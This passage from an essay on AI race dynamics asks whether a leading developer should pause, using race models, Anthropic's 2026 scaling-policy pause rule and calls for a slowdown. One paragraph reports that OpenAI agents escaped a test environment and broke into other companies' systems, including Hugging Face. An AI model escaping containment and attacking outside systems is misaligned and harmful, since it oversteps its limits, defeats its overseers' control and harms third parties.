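Having more agents is less of an advantage to the leader if most of them are busy with something else. Suppose the leader runs 10,000 agents and assigns 2 per cent of them to look for new paradigms, while 30 neolabs each assign 20 agents to the same search. The leader then has 200 agents searching and the neolabs have 600. If every agent is equally likely to make the discovery first, there is a 75 per cent chance that it happens at a neolab, although the chance for any particular neolab is only 2.5 per cent. If the leader assigned 10 per cent of its agents instead, its own chance would rise from 25 to 62.5 per cent.

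So automated research helps the leader most if the leader is willing to work on ideas that don't fit its current plans. It would still have a large advantage in full-scale experiments, because it has the chips to run them. If the new method worked on a gaming chip, as Byrnes expects, that advantage would almost disappear.

Agents could also help a leader notice a challenger. Autoscience says that researchers publish more than 2,000 machine-learning papers a week, far too many for any human team to evaluate. If an automated test of each paper cost $1,000, testing them all would cost about $104 million a year, which a leading developer could afford. The tests would miss methods that work well only at large scale, and they couldn't detect work at a lab like SSI that doesn't publish. But they would make a leader less likely to overlook an important published idea, and Byrnes expects the crucial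 work to appear in public.

### Hiring, buying or copying the challenger

A leader that spots a promising lab can try to hire its researchers. Thinking Machines lost two founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026, a few months after a third, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta. According to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2026), the largest technology companies are offering AI experts more than $300 million. Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* (2026), an Israeli report on the new labs, describes investors using first funding rounds of $100 million or $200 million to hold on to about 15 top researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta can make them an offer.

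Hiring researchers who know a method is quicker than working it out from scratch, because they know which experiments failed as well as which succeeded. Hiring works least well on researchers who think they are about to build AGI. They may care more about controlling it than about salary, and may own shares that would be worth more than the salary if they succeeded.

The leader could also buy the whole lab, or strike a deal with it like the one that brought Shazeer back to Google. CNBC reported that Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025 and, when Sutskever refused, recruited SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross. FutureSearch counts an acquisition as a failure to reach the frontier independently, but it would help the buyer avoid being overtaken. Buying every promising lab would be far more expensive, as preemption is in models with several possible methods, and competition authorities might object.

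Investing is cheaper, and Google has done a lot of it. It has backed Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop, and GV, its parent company's venture fund, has backed Flapping Airplanes. An investor is likely to hear of a company's breakthrough sooner than an outsider would, especially if the company needs more money to test the idea at scale, though investing doesn't guarantee access to its research.

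A leader may be too committed to its own approach to copy a challenger, even when it knows exactly what the challenger is doing. In Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs*, the firm's investors say that large developers are unlikely to pursue diffusion language models because the usual approach is still producing such good results. Diffusion models start with a scrambled passage and improve all of it at once instead of writing one token after another. Radical Ventures has an interest in believing that large companies will leave openings for small ones, but Seagate turned down the smaller disk drive for a similar reason. Keeping a small team on each serious alternative would limit the leader's risk.

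Other large companies can hire, buy and copy too. Suppose a neolab found a much better method and the leader hesitated over the price. A company in third or fourth place, with plenty of chips but little chance of winning with its present models, might pay more. It could then use the new method at full scale without having to build up a small lab first. A new paradigm seems more likely to displace the leader this way than through a small, unknown team working alone, and the challenger would at least be a company the leader already knew.

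## Whether a leader that could be leapfrogged should slow down

A leader can't rule out that a rival will discover or buy a much better method. It can still ask how much a pause would increase that risk, and whether the pause would improve safety enough to justify the increase.

Suppose a leader is 18 months from its goal and is considering a six-month pause for safety work. All the numbers in this example are invented. Leaps that would overtake the leader arrive at random, at a constant rate of *r* a year, so the chance of at least one in *T* years is

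1 − exp(−*rT*).

The pause lengthens *T* from 1.5 years to 2.

| Rate of leaps | Chance of being overtaken without a pause | Chance with a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| 20% a year | 26% | 33% |
| 50% a year | 53% | 63% |

This calculation should include only leaps that meet all four conditions for a warranted fear. That excludes any leap the leader could copy in time, as rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning models. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like paradigm will take 5 to 25 years to arrive. Treating that as an average waiting time gives a rate of 4 to 20 per cent a year, so rates of 5 and 20 per cent seem easier to defend than 50 per cent, though there is little evidence for any of them.

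The leader also has to compare three outcomes. Count a safe success by the leader as 1, a disastrous accident as 0, and being overtaken as *v*. Let *a* be the accident risk if the leader doesn't pause, and *b* the risk if it does. The pause is worthwhile if

1 − *b* > *v* + (1 − *a* − *v*) × exp(*r*/2).

If the accident risk without a pause is 20 per cent, the pause must bring it below these levels:

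| Rate of leaps | If being overtaken is as bad as an accident (*v* = 0) | If it is half as bad (*v* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 18.0% | 19.2% |
| 20% a year | 11.6% | 16.8% |
| 50% a year | No reduction is enough | 11.5% |

With a 5 per cent annual chance of being overtaken, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts accident risk by two percentage points, even on the most pessimistic view of what being overtaken would mean. A leader with that view shouldn't pause if the annual chance is 50 per cent, even if pausing would make its system perfectly safe.

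The condition doesn't depend on the 18 months, because a leader could be leapfrogged during that time whether or not it pauses. Only the length of the pause matters, so a leader three years from its goal should make the same choice.

The decision depends heavily on *v*. A leader that considers every rival reckless will set *v* near zero, and a challenger with an unfamiliar method may have had little time to learn how to make it safe. But if the challenger would be about as careful as the leader and use AI about as well, *v* is 0.8 in this example. Being overtaken is then no worse than carrying on as planned, so any reduction in accident risk justifies the pause.

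### How a pause shrinks the lead

So far we have assumed that the rate of dangerous leaps stays the same during the pause. This makes pausing look safer than it is. A leap must be bigger than the lead to overtake the leader, and the lead shrinks while the leader waits, so smaller leaps become dangerous.

A leap can be measured in months of ordinary progress, starting from the closest follower's position. In one hypothetical case, there is a 50 per cent chance of a leap each year, and half of leaps are worth more than six months, a quarter more than 12 and a sixteenth more than 24. The follower keeps advancing at the leader's normal pace, so a six-month pause by the leader cuts a 12-month lead to six. In the alternative case, very large leaps are nearly as likely as small ones, and 90 per cent of leaps are worth more than 24 months.

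| | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Large leaps are rare, no pause | 17% | 5% |
| Large leaps are rare, six-month pause | 37% | 11% |
| Most leaps are very large, no pause | 51% | 49% |
| Most leaps are very large, six-month pause | 62% | 60% |

If large leaps are rare, the leader with the longer lead can pause and still be less likely to be overtaken than the other leader would be without pausing. Pausing raises its chance of being overtaken by 6 percentage points, and the other leader's by 20. Most of that increase comes from the shrinking lead, not from the extra six months. If most leaps are very large, doubling the lead barely reduces the chance of being overtaken.

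The argument that no lead is ever long enough therefore depends on how large leaps are, as well as how often they happen. AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in technology suggests that very large ones are unusual. Byrnes's scenario is the main reason to think AI could be an exception.

### What racing can prevent

At a rate of 50 per cent a year, the leader in the first example has a 53 per cent chance of being overtaken even if it never pauses. Racing leaves rivals less time to make a leap, but it doesn't stop them from having ideas. Racing may even help them, because they learn from whatever the leader releases or leaks.

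Racing would prevent a leap if it led the leader to find the new method first. But racing can also worsen lock-in, which makes the leader less likely to find that method.

Suppose the leader uses the pause to test other laboratories' ideas and prepare to copy them, which cuts the rate of harmful leaps from 50 to 25 per cent a year. Its chance of being overtaken is then 39 per cent over two years, compared with 53 per cent if it raced for 18 months. A leader that seriously feared leapfrogging could pause the training of larger models and still look for alternatives through small experiments with new methods.

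### Visible rivals and hidden ones

Formal models of AI races include how rivals respond to one another, which these calculations leave out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) fully specifies the kind of race that Bostrom used as an illustration in *Superintelligence*. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

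If all the teams can see one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the leader chooses

safety = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6. The second team could draw level by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the second team has nothing to gain by competing. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth more than the 0.4 it would get from the leader's success, and it would compete.

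A leader chooses differently when it doesn't know its rivals' capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half that capability.

| What a team with capability 1.6 knows about its rival | Its safety level |
|---|---|
| The rival's capability is 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| The rival's capability is 0.5 | 1 |

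A leader that is comfortably ahead gives up some safety when it can't see how capable its rival is, but it gives up far more when it can see a rival close behind. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the overall chance of disaster in this example is 42 per cent if both teams know each other's capability as well as their own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows either one.

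In this model the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two countries have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. The stronger country almost always wins when *m* is high, but when it is low, a weaker country may stumble on the right idea and win, which is close to what people mean by leapfrogging. The table shows how much a country gains by giving up 0.1 of safety for 0.1 of performance while its rival changes neither.

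| | Level with its rival | Ahead by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Luck matters a lot (*m* = 1) | 50% rises to 52.5% | 62.2% rises to 64.6% |
| Luck hardly matters (*m* = 10) | 50% rises to 73.1% | 99.3% rises to 99.8% |

Luck reduces the pressure to race between evenly matched countries, because cutting corners gains them so little. It has the opposite effect on a clear leader, which without luck is nearly certain to win and gains almost nothing by hurrying. With luck, the leader always has a little to gain. But giving up a tenth of full safety gains it only 2.4 points, so when a race depends on lucky ideas, the leader has reason to worry but not much reason to race.

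Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that revealing everyone's capabilities is safer than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less intensely, while those that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety. The first effect is larger when luck matters. So a leader worried about hidden rivals would often benefit from more openness, even though *Racing to the Precipice* makes openness look dangerous.

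They also point out that scientists in both the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme cited a rival's potential to catch up as a reason to put performance before safety.

A wide lead can also make a follower more dangerous. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the paper shows that a wider lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

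### How long a halted leader stays ahead

None of these models measures time in months, so a leader can't use them to work out how long it could safely wait. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops.

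It takes that long because most of the follower's progress comes from the leader. In a simplified version with a constant pace of research, the gap is 100 steps and the follower at first advances by about 16.7 steps a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from ideas that spread from the leader. At that pace it would close the gap in six months. But each month it learns only a fixed fraction of the remaining gap from the leader, about 13 per cent, so once the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up. It covers 69 steps in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining 31.

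In general, if the follower's own research is worth *a* steps a month, the gap is *G*, and a fraction δ of it closes each month through borrowed ideas, the follower catches up in

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

months. In Gan's full calculation, borrowed ideas supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. A follower that kept pace entirely by its own research would catch a halted leader in 6.0 months. If it also had as much computing as the leader, it would need only 4.4.

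Those cases are closer to leapfrogging, because a challenger with its own method doesn't run out of things to borrow. But progress is still smooth in all of them. In the simplified version, a sudden leap of 100 steps, worth six months of ordinary progress, would end the lead at once. A leap of 31 steps, worth less than two months, would cut the leader's time from 12 months to just under 10 if it came on the first day. If it came halfway through the pause, the follower would catch up immediately.

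An efficiency breakthrough would act more gradually. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a method ten times as efficient would make the follower's own research about 3.2 times as fast. That would cut the 12 months to about six. A leader relying on the full 12 months would be badly wrong but would still have time to respond if it noticed.

### What the pause buys

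Gan also estimates the danger of each policy. The leader's safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk from every later system. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country while the follower races. The middle column assumes that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other, and the last column assumes that it can't.

| Leader's policy | First to finish ends the danger | Danger continues until both finish |
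|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research computing moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, research computing moved to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Steady slow pace: 5% of computing on research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slowing whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

A pause spent serving customers achieves little. A risk ceiling raises the risk, although it would lower it if the leader had no rival. The ceiling slows the leader near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up with equally dangerous systems of its own. So in this model, a leader that intends to use its lead for safety should do so early.

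A pause also delays the finish by less than its own length, because computing keeps accumulating while the leader waits and lets it work faster afterwards. Under Gan's assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start delays the finish by only about five months. Under the same assumptions, if the leader in the first example took its six-month pause at the start, it would finish after about 20 months instead of 24. At a leap rate of 50 per cent a year, its chance of being overtaken would be 57 per cent instead of 63.

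By Gan's figures, the pause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 20 to 71 per cent. Even if being leapfrogged were as bad as a catastrophe and could happen only to a leader that had paused, pausing would still be the better choice as long as leaps arrived at a rate of less than about 65 per cent a year. Both assumptions are very unfavourable to the pause.

This depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. The 18 months, the follower's lag and the 75 per cent risk from the leader's AI alone are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan treats them as a scenario, not as estimates. Someone who thinks the accident risk is 2 per cent can lower it by at most two percentage points by pausing, and could reasonably refuse to pause even if leaps are rare. The large benefit also disappears if finishing first doesn't end the danger from others.

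### Agreements and secret advances

If both countries stop, neither loses ground to the other, and the leader need not fear being overtaken by any known follower. Either country could still advance in secret, and Gan asks how much monitoring would prevent this.

In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time, *p*, satisfies

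3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5,

which means that *p* must be at least 32 per cent. Inspectors have until the follower catches up to find the secret programme. The less time they have, the more intensive the monitoring must be, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the assumed cost, the agreement works only if catching up would take at least 6.89 months.

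The follower's catch-up time gets shorter even if both countries obey, because their chips keep accumulating and a secret programme started later would run faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
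| Inspectors also verify equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Follower keeps pace without borrowing ideas | Never holds |

The last row matters most for leapfrogging. A follower that doesn't need the leader's ideas could catch up in six months, too quickly for monitoring that both countries would be willing to pay for. If a sudden leap were possible, a leader that seemed to be 12 months ahead might not really have that much time. Inspectors who count chips and audit data centres would also have trouble detecting a method that needs very few chips.

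*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers whether firms could restrain themselves without inspectors or governments. In its model, unlike the one in *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can start again. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 to 1, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed *g*. There is no risk until the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk of one may grow as the firm gets further ahead.

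Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race and 10 per cent if both keep to the speed of safety, with *g* = 0.5. If the firms start level with safety, each does better when both slow down, as long as racing carries a disaster risk above about 10 per cent a year. In the model as a whole, the firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

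When one firm is ahead, pacing means that the follower races while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then waits until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up. This leader has no reason to fear being leapfrogged, because it can see where the follower is and knows its top speed.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its internal capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. Pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If both firms are supposed to move at half speed and one secretly moves at full speed for six months, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. If a new method let it move at four times full speed, the lead would equal 21 months. As in the 1983 patent-race model, a leader's safe options depend on how much a rival could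 gain before anyone notices.

### More rivals and different technologies

A new method may also bring new competitors into the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to a UChicago Harris summary (2026), each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. Firms may even race when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

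Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a rival is certain to build AGI, with a 60 per cent chance of a catastrophe that gives every firm a payoff of −10. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 12 and the other firms get 0. A firm that stays out of the race can expect −6. A firm that joins and has an even chance of winning can expect 0.4 × 0.5 × 12 − 6 = −3.6. Joining has a negative expected payoff but is still better than staying out, as long as it doesn't add much to the danger.

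In the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. A leader considering a pause should therefore count how the pause would affect known rivals, which the first calculation left out. An unknown challenger may also slow down if it follows the news, but the leader can't check whether it has.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when two competing firms release an AI system that may be unsafe. Releasing early wins a larger market share, which can tempt both firms to release too soon. Sometimes a firm releases too soon only because it expects the other to. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

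They find that such a race is more likely when the two technologies are similar. Releasing first helps mainly when both systems turn out to be safe, since an unsafe rival would have to withdraw anyway. If each system has an even chance of being safe, both are safe half the time when they are identical but only a quarter of the time when they are unrelated. The leader therefore has less reason to hurry a release when the challenger uses a completely different method than when it has a near copy of the leader's system. The model assumes that an unsafe system can be withdrawn without further harm, so this conclusion doesn't cover accidents that can't be undone.

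How close the prize is also matters. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy has done best. Unsafe development spreads when the prize is close, unless the risk of a setback is high. When the prize is far off, the income from each round matters more, so safe development does better. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the prize is near, everyone would be better off developing safely once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 per cent, but safe development doesn't become dominant until the risk reaches 78 per cent. A leader that expects a leap to bring a distant prize suddenly closer might behave as if the prize were already near.

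### An experiment with leaders and followers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on that simulation, tested a similar race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

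Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, but the main prize was 100 units of play money, worth £2, for the player who had gone furthest. Players who tied shared it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

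| Maximum risk | Share of Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |
| All participants | 58.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted less Unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. One reason may be that choosing Unsafe just once could greatly increase a player's expected earnings in both groups. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same for nine rounds earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 units when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, or 99 when it is 90.

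Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. In one of the simpler statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round.

One player in the experiment leads whenever the two aren't level, and the paper concludes that being ahead reduced Unsafe play. The evidence for this is fragile. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) and lost significance when the model left out players' first-round choices. When the leader had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate was that each extra step ahead slightly raised the odds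 of an Unsafe choice. All the findings about position came from exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned.

Both players could also see each other's progress, and a follower could gain at most half a step per round, so a leader two steps ahead could be sure of staying in front for at least three more rounds. To test the fear of leapfrogging, researchers would have to hide the follower's position or give the follower a small chance of a sudden jump, then see whether leaders stopped choosing Safe.

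## Anthropic's 2026 pause rule and the problem of judging a lead

Players in the race experiment could see exactly how far ahead they were, but a real developer has to estimate its lead. In February 2026, Anthropic made one of its main safety commitments depend on such an estimate.

### What the rule requires

The commitment is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did.

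Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), if the company has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model," it will require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

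If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary until it can. Anthropic does not promise to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless.

In version 3.0, a highly capable model was roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, keeps the lead condition but changes this definition. Anthropic's models now qualify if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, so a year at double the pace would multiply it by 9² = 81. Under this definition, the rule wouldn't bind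 Anthropic if a researcher's idea put it far ahead, unless the resulting models could also take over or greatly speed up its research.

### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics said

Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the most careless would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without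 help from regulators.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and that it made future agreements between developers harder. In a second post under that title, he calls the new version a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

The old promise may have been weaker than it looked, though. An Anthropic employee who takes much of the responsibility for the change writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy said the real condition had always been whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

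Anthropic has since clarified that it may also pause when the rule doesn't require it, a change it made in version 3.1, in April (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.4 it goes further, saying it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. More changes may follow, since according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

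### What would count as clear evidence

Anthropic can estimate its lead over OpenAI or DeepSeek, but not over a company it has never heard of. On a strict reading, the pause rule requires Anthropic to show that no such company exists, or at least that none is close.

Suppose "clear evidence" means being at least 95 per cent sure. In this invented example, known rivals have a 3 per cent chance of building a highly capable model within a year, and unseen rivals 6 per cent.

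| Meaning of "soon" | No known rival succeeds | No unseen rival succeeds | Nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 6 months | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Within 12 months | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Within 24 months | 94% | 88% | 83% |

Anthropic meets the condition if "soon" means within six months, but not if it means within a year. Over a year, even perfect knowledge of its known rivals would bring it only to 94 per cent, short of the 95 needed. The appendix containing the rule gives no figure for "soon", "clear evidence" or "significant lead".

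The appendix also doesn't distinguish known competitors from unknown ones, or mention rivals with a different method. Anthropic warns there that it will often lack the information to tell whether the rule applies, and will have to use its best judgement. A company that wanted to pause could reasonably treat an unseen rival as too speculative to count, while one that wanted to continue could say it had no clear evidence of a lead.

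The rule's wording makes it easier for Anthropic to continue development than to pause. Anthropic needs clear evidence before the rule obliges it to delay, but it can end the delay as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. A rumour about a promising new laboratory might be enough to end it. If the rule instead required a delay unless there was clear evidence of a close competitor, unknown rivals could never prevent a pause, and Anthropic would bear the risk of being wrong about them.

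The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* becomes more cautious as its lead grows, which is also the aim of Anthropic's rule. When that leader can't tell how far along its rival is, it gives up some safety but keeps much of it. Anthropic's rule, by contrast, no longer requires any delay once there is enough doubt about the lead.

### Slowing down in 2026

Most developers who called for a slowdown in 2026 wanted others to slow down too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated pause or slowdown in June because AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said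 that competitive pressure prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone.

OpenAI's Dean Ball, who signed the letter, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace that would still be much faster than today's. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

OpenAI did pause some of its work without waiting for an agreement. In July, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a pause in parts of OpenAI's frontier development, and quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as saying that no laboratory had solved safety well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer." OpenAI was responding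 to an accident, so the pause is not evidence that it was confident in its lead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also cited the Hugging Face attack, along with AI's growing role in building its successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
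3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which doesn't require it to slow down. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for safety research.

In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, from that month to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

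Amodei estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up about half of a lead over another American company, but only 12 to 23 per cent of a lead over China. The actual loss should be smaller, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

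A lead of a few months is hard to reconcile with clear evidence that no competitor is close, so the delay looks like Anthropic using its freedom to pause in other circumstances rather than applying its lead rule. A short, fixed delay also avoids much of the problem of proving a lead, because the company only has to decide how much ground it can accept losing. But Amodei said he would extend this one if security work wasn't far enough along by January, and an extension would raise that problem again.

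Outsiders can't easily check any of this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training begins. It adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October. The disclosure makes the delay more likely to be real, because false statements to investors carry legal risks, but it doesn't show how much progress Anthropic gave up.

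There is better evidence that Anthropic has held back a product to its own disadvantage. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", the same article reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that several of Anthropic's cautious decisions hurt the company, but thinks other considerations sometimes left it little choice.

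### Which rivals developers fear

Almost all the rivals named in this debate are already known. Kaplan talked about competitors that were already moving fast, and the letter's signatories described pressure between existing laboratories. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

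There is little documented evidence that developers fear an unknown company with an unseen method. They may worry about it privately, and a company that suspected a secret breakthrough elsewhere might not say so. But the reasons developers give publicly are enough to explain their reluctance to slow down. Those statements are weak evidence that a leader far ahead of every known rival would keep racing, because no developer was in that position in 2026.

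Known companies can also have abilities their competitors don't know about. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than its newest product had produced a proof for one of mathematics' most famous unsolved problems. Competitors couldn't have measured that model from outside. This kind of surprise is better documented than a breakthrough by a newcomer, and a leader has more ways to prepare for it.

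How much a leader fears a rival also depends on what it thinks it could still do from behind. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic commented in the autumn that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei is less absolute in his November essay, where he writes that a company can raise the industry's standards by example, and that this works better from first place but still works somewhat from behind. If so, being overtaken would set back Anthropic's safety work without ending it.

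### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine the training process as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November and that OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of them.

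An evaluator who could see a company's training runs might notice a much cheaper method months before the first product appeared. But companies won't let evaluators pass their trade secrets to competitors, including the leader. Anthropic's policy already forbids the outside reviewers of its risk reports from disclosing confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size.

Evaluators could still answer a narrow question, such as whether a company expects to have a highly capable model within six months. If evaluators at every leading laboratory did this, Anthropic would have far better evidence for applying its own rule, without learning how any company's methods work. This would not detect a newcomer that has no evaluators. Anthropic also recommends that regulators try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. That is reasonable for most small companies, but a small team with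 a powerful new method might be among the last to get an inspector.

Evaluators also need to know what to measure. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress that could help with pacing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Tracking perplexity could reveal a sudden improvement in language models, but a system that learned from video or from its own experience might not have a perplexity.

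### Counting chips

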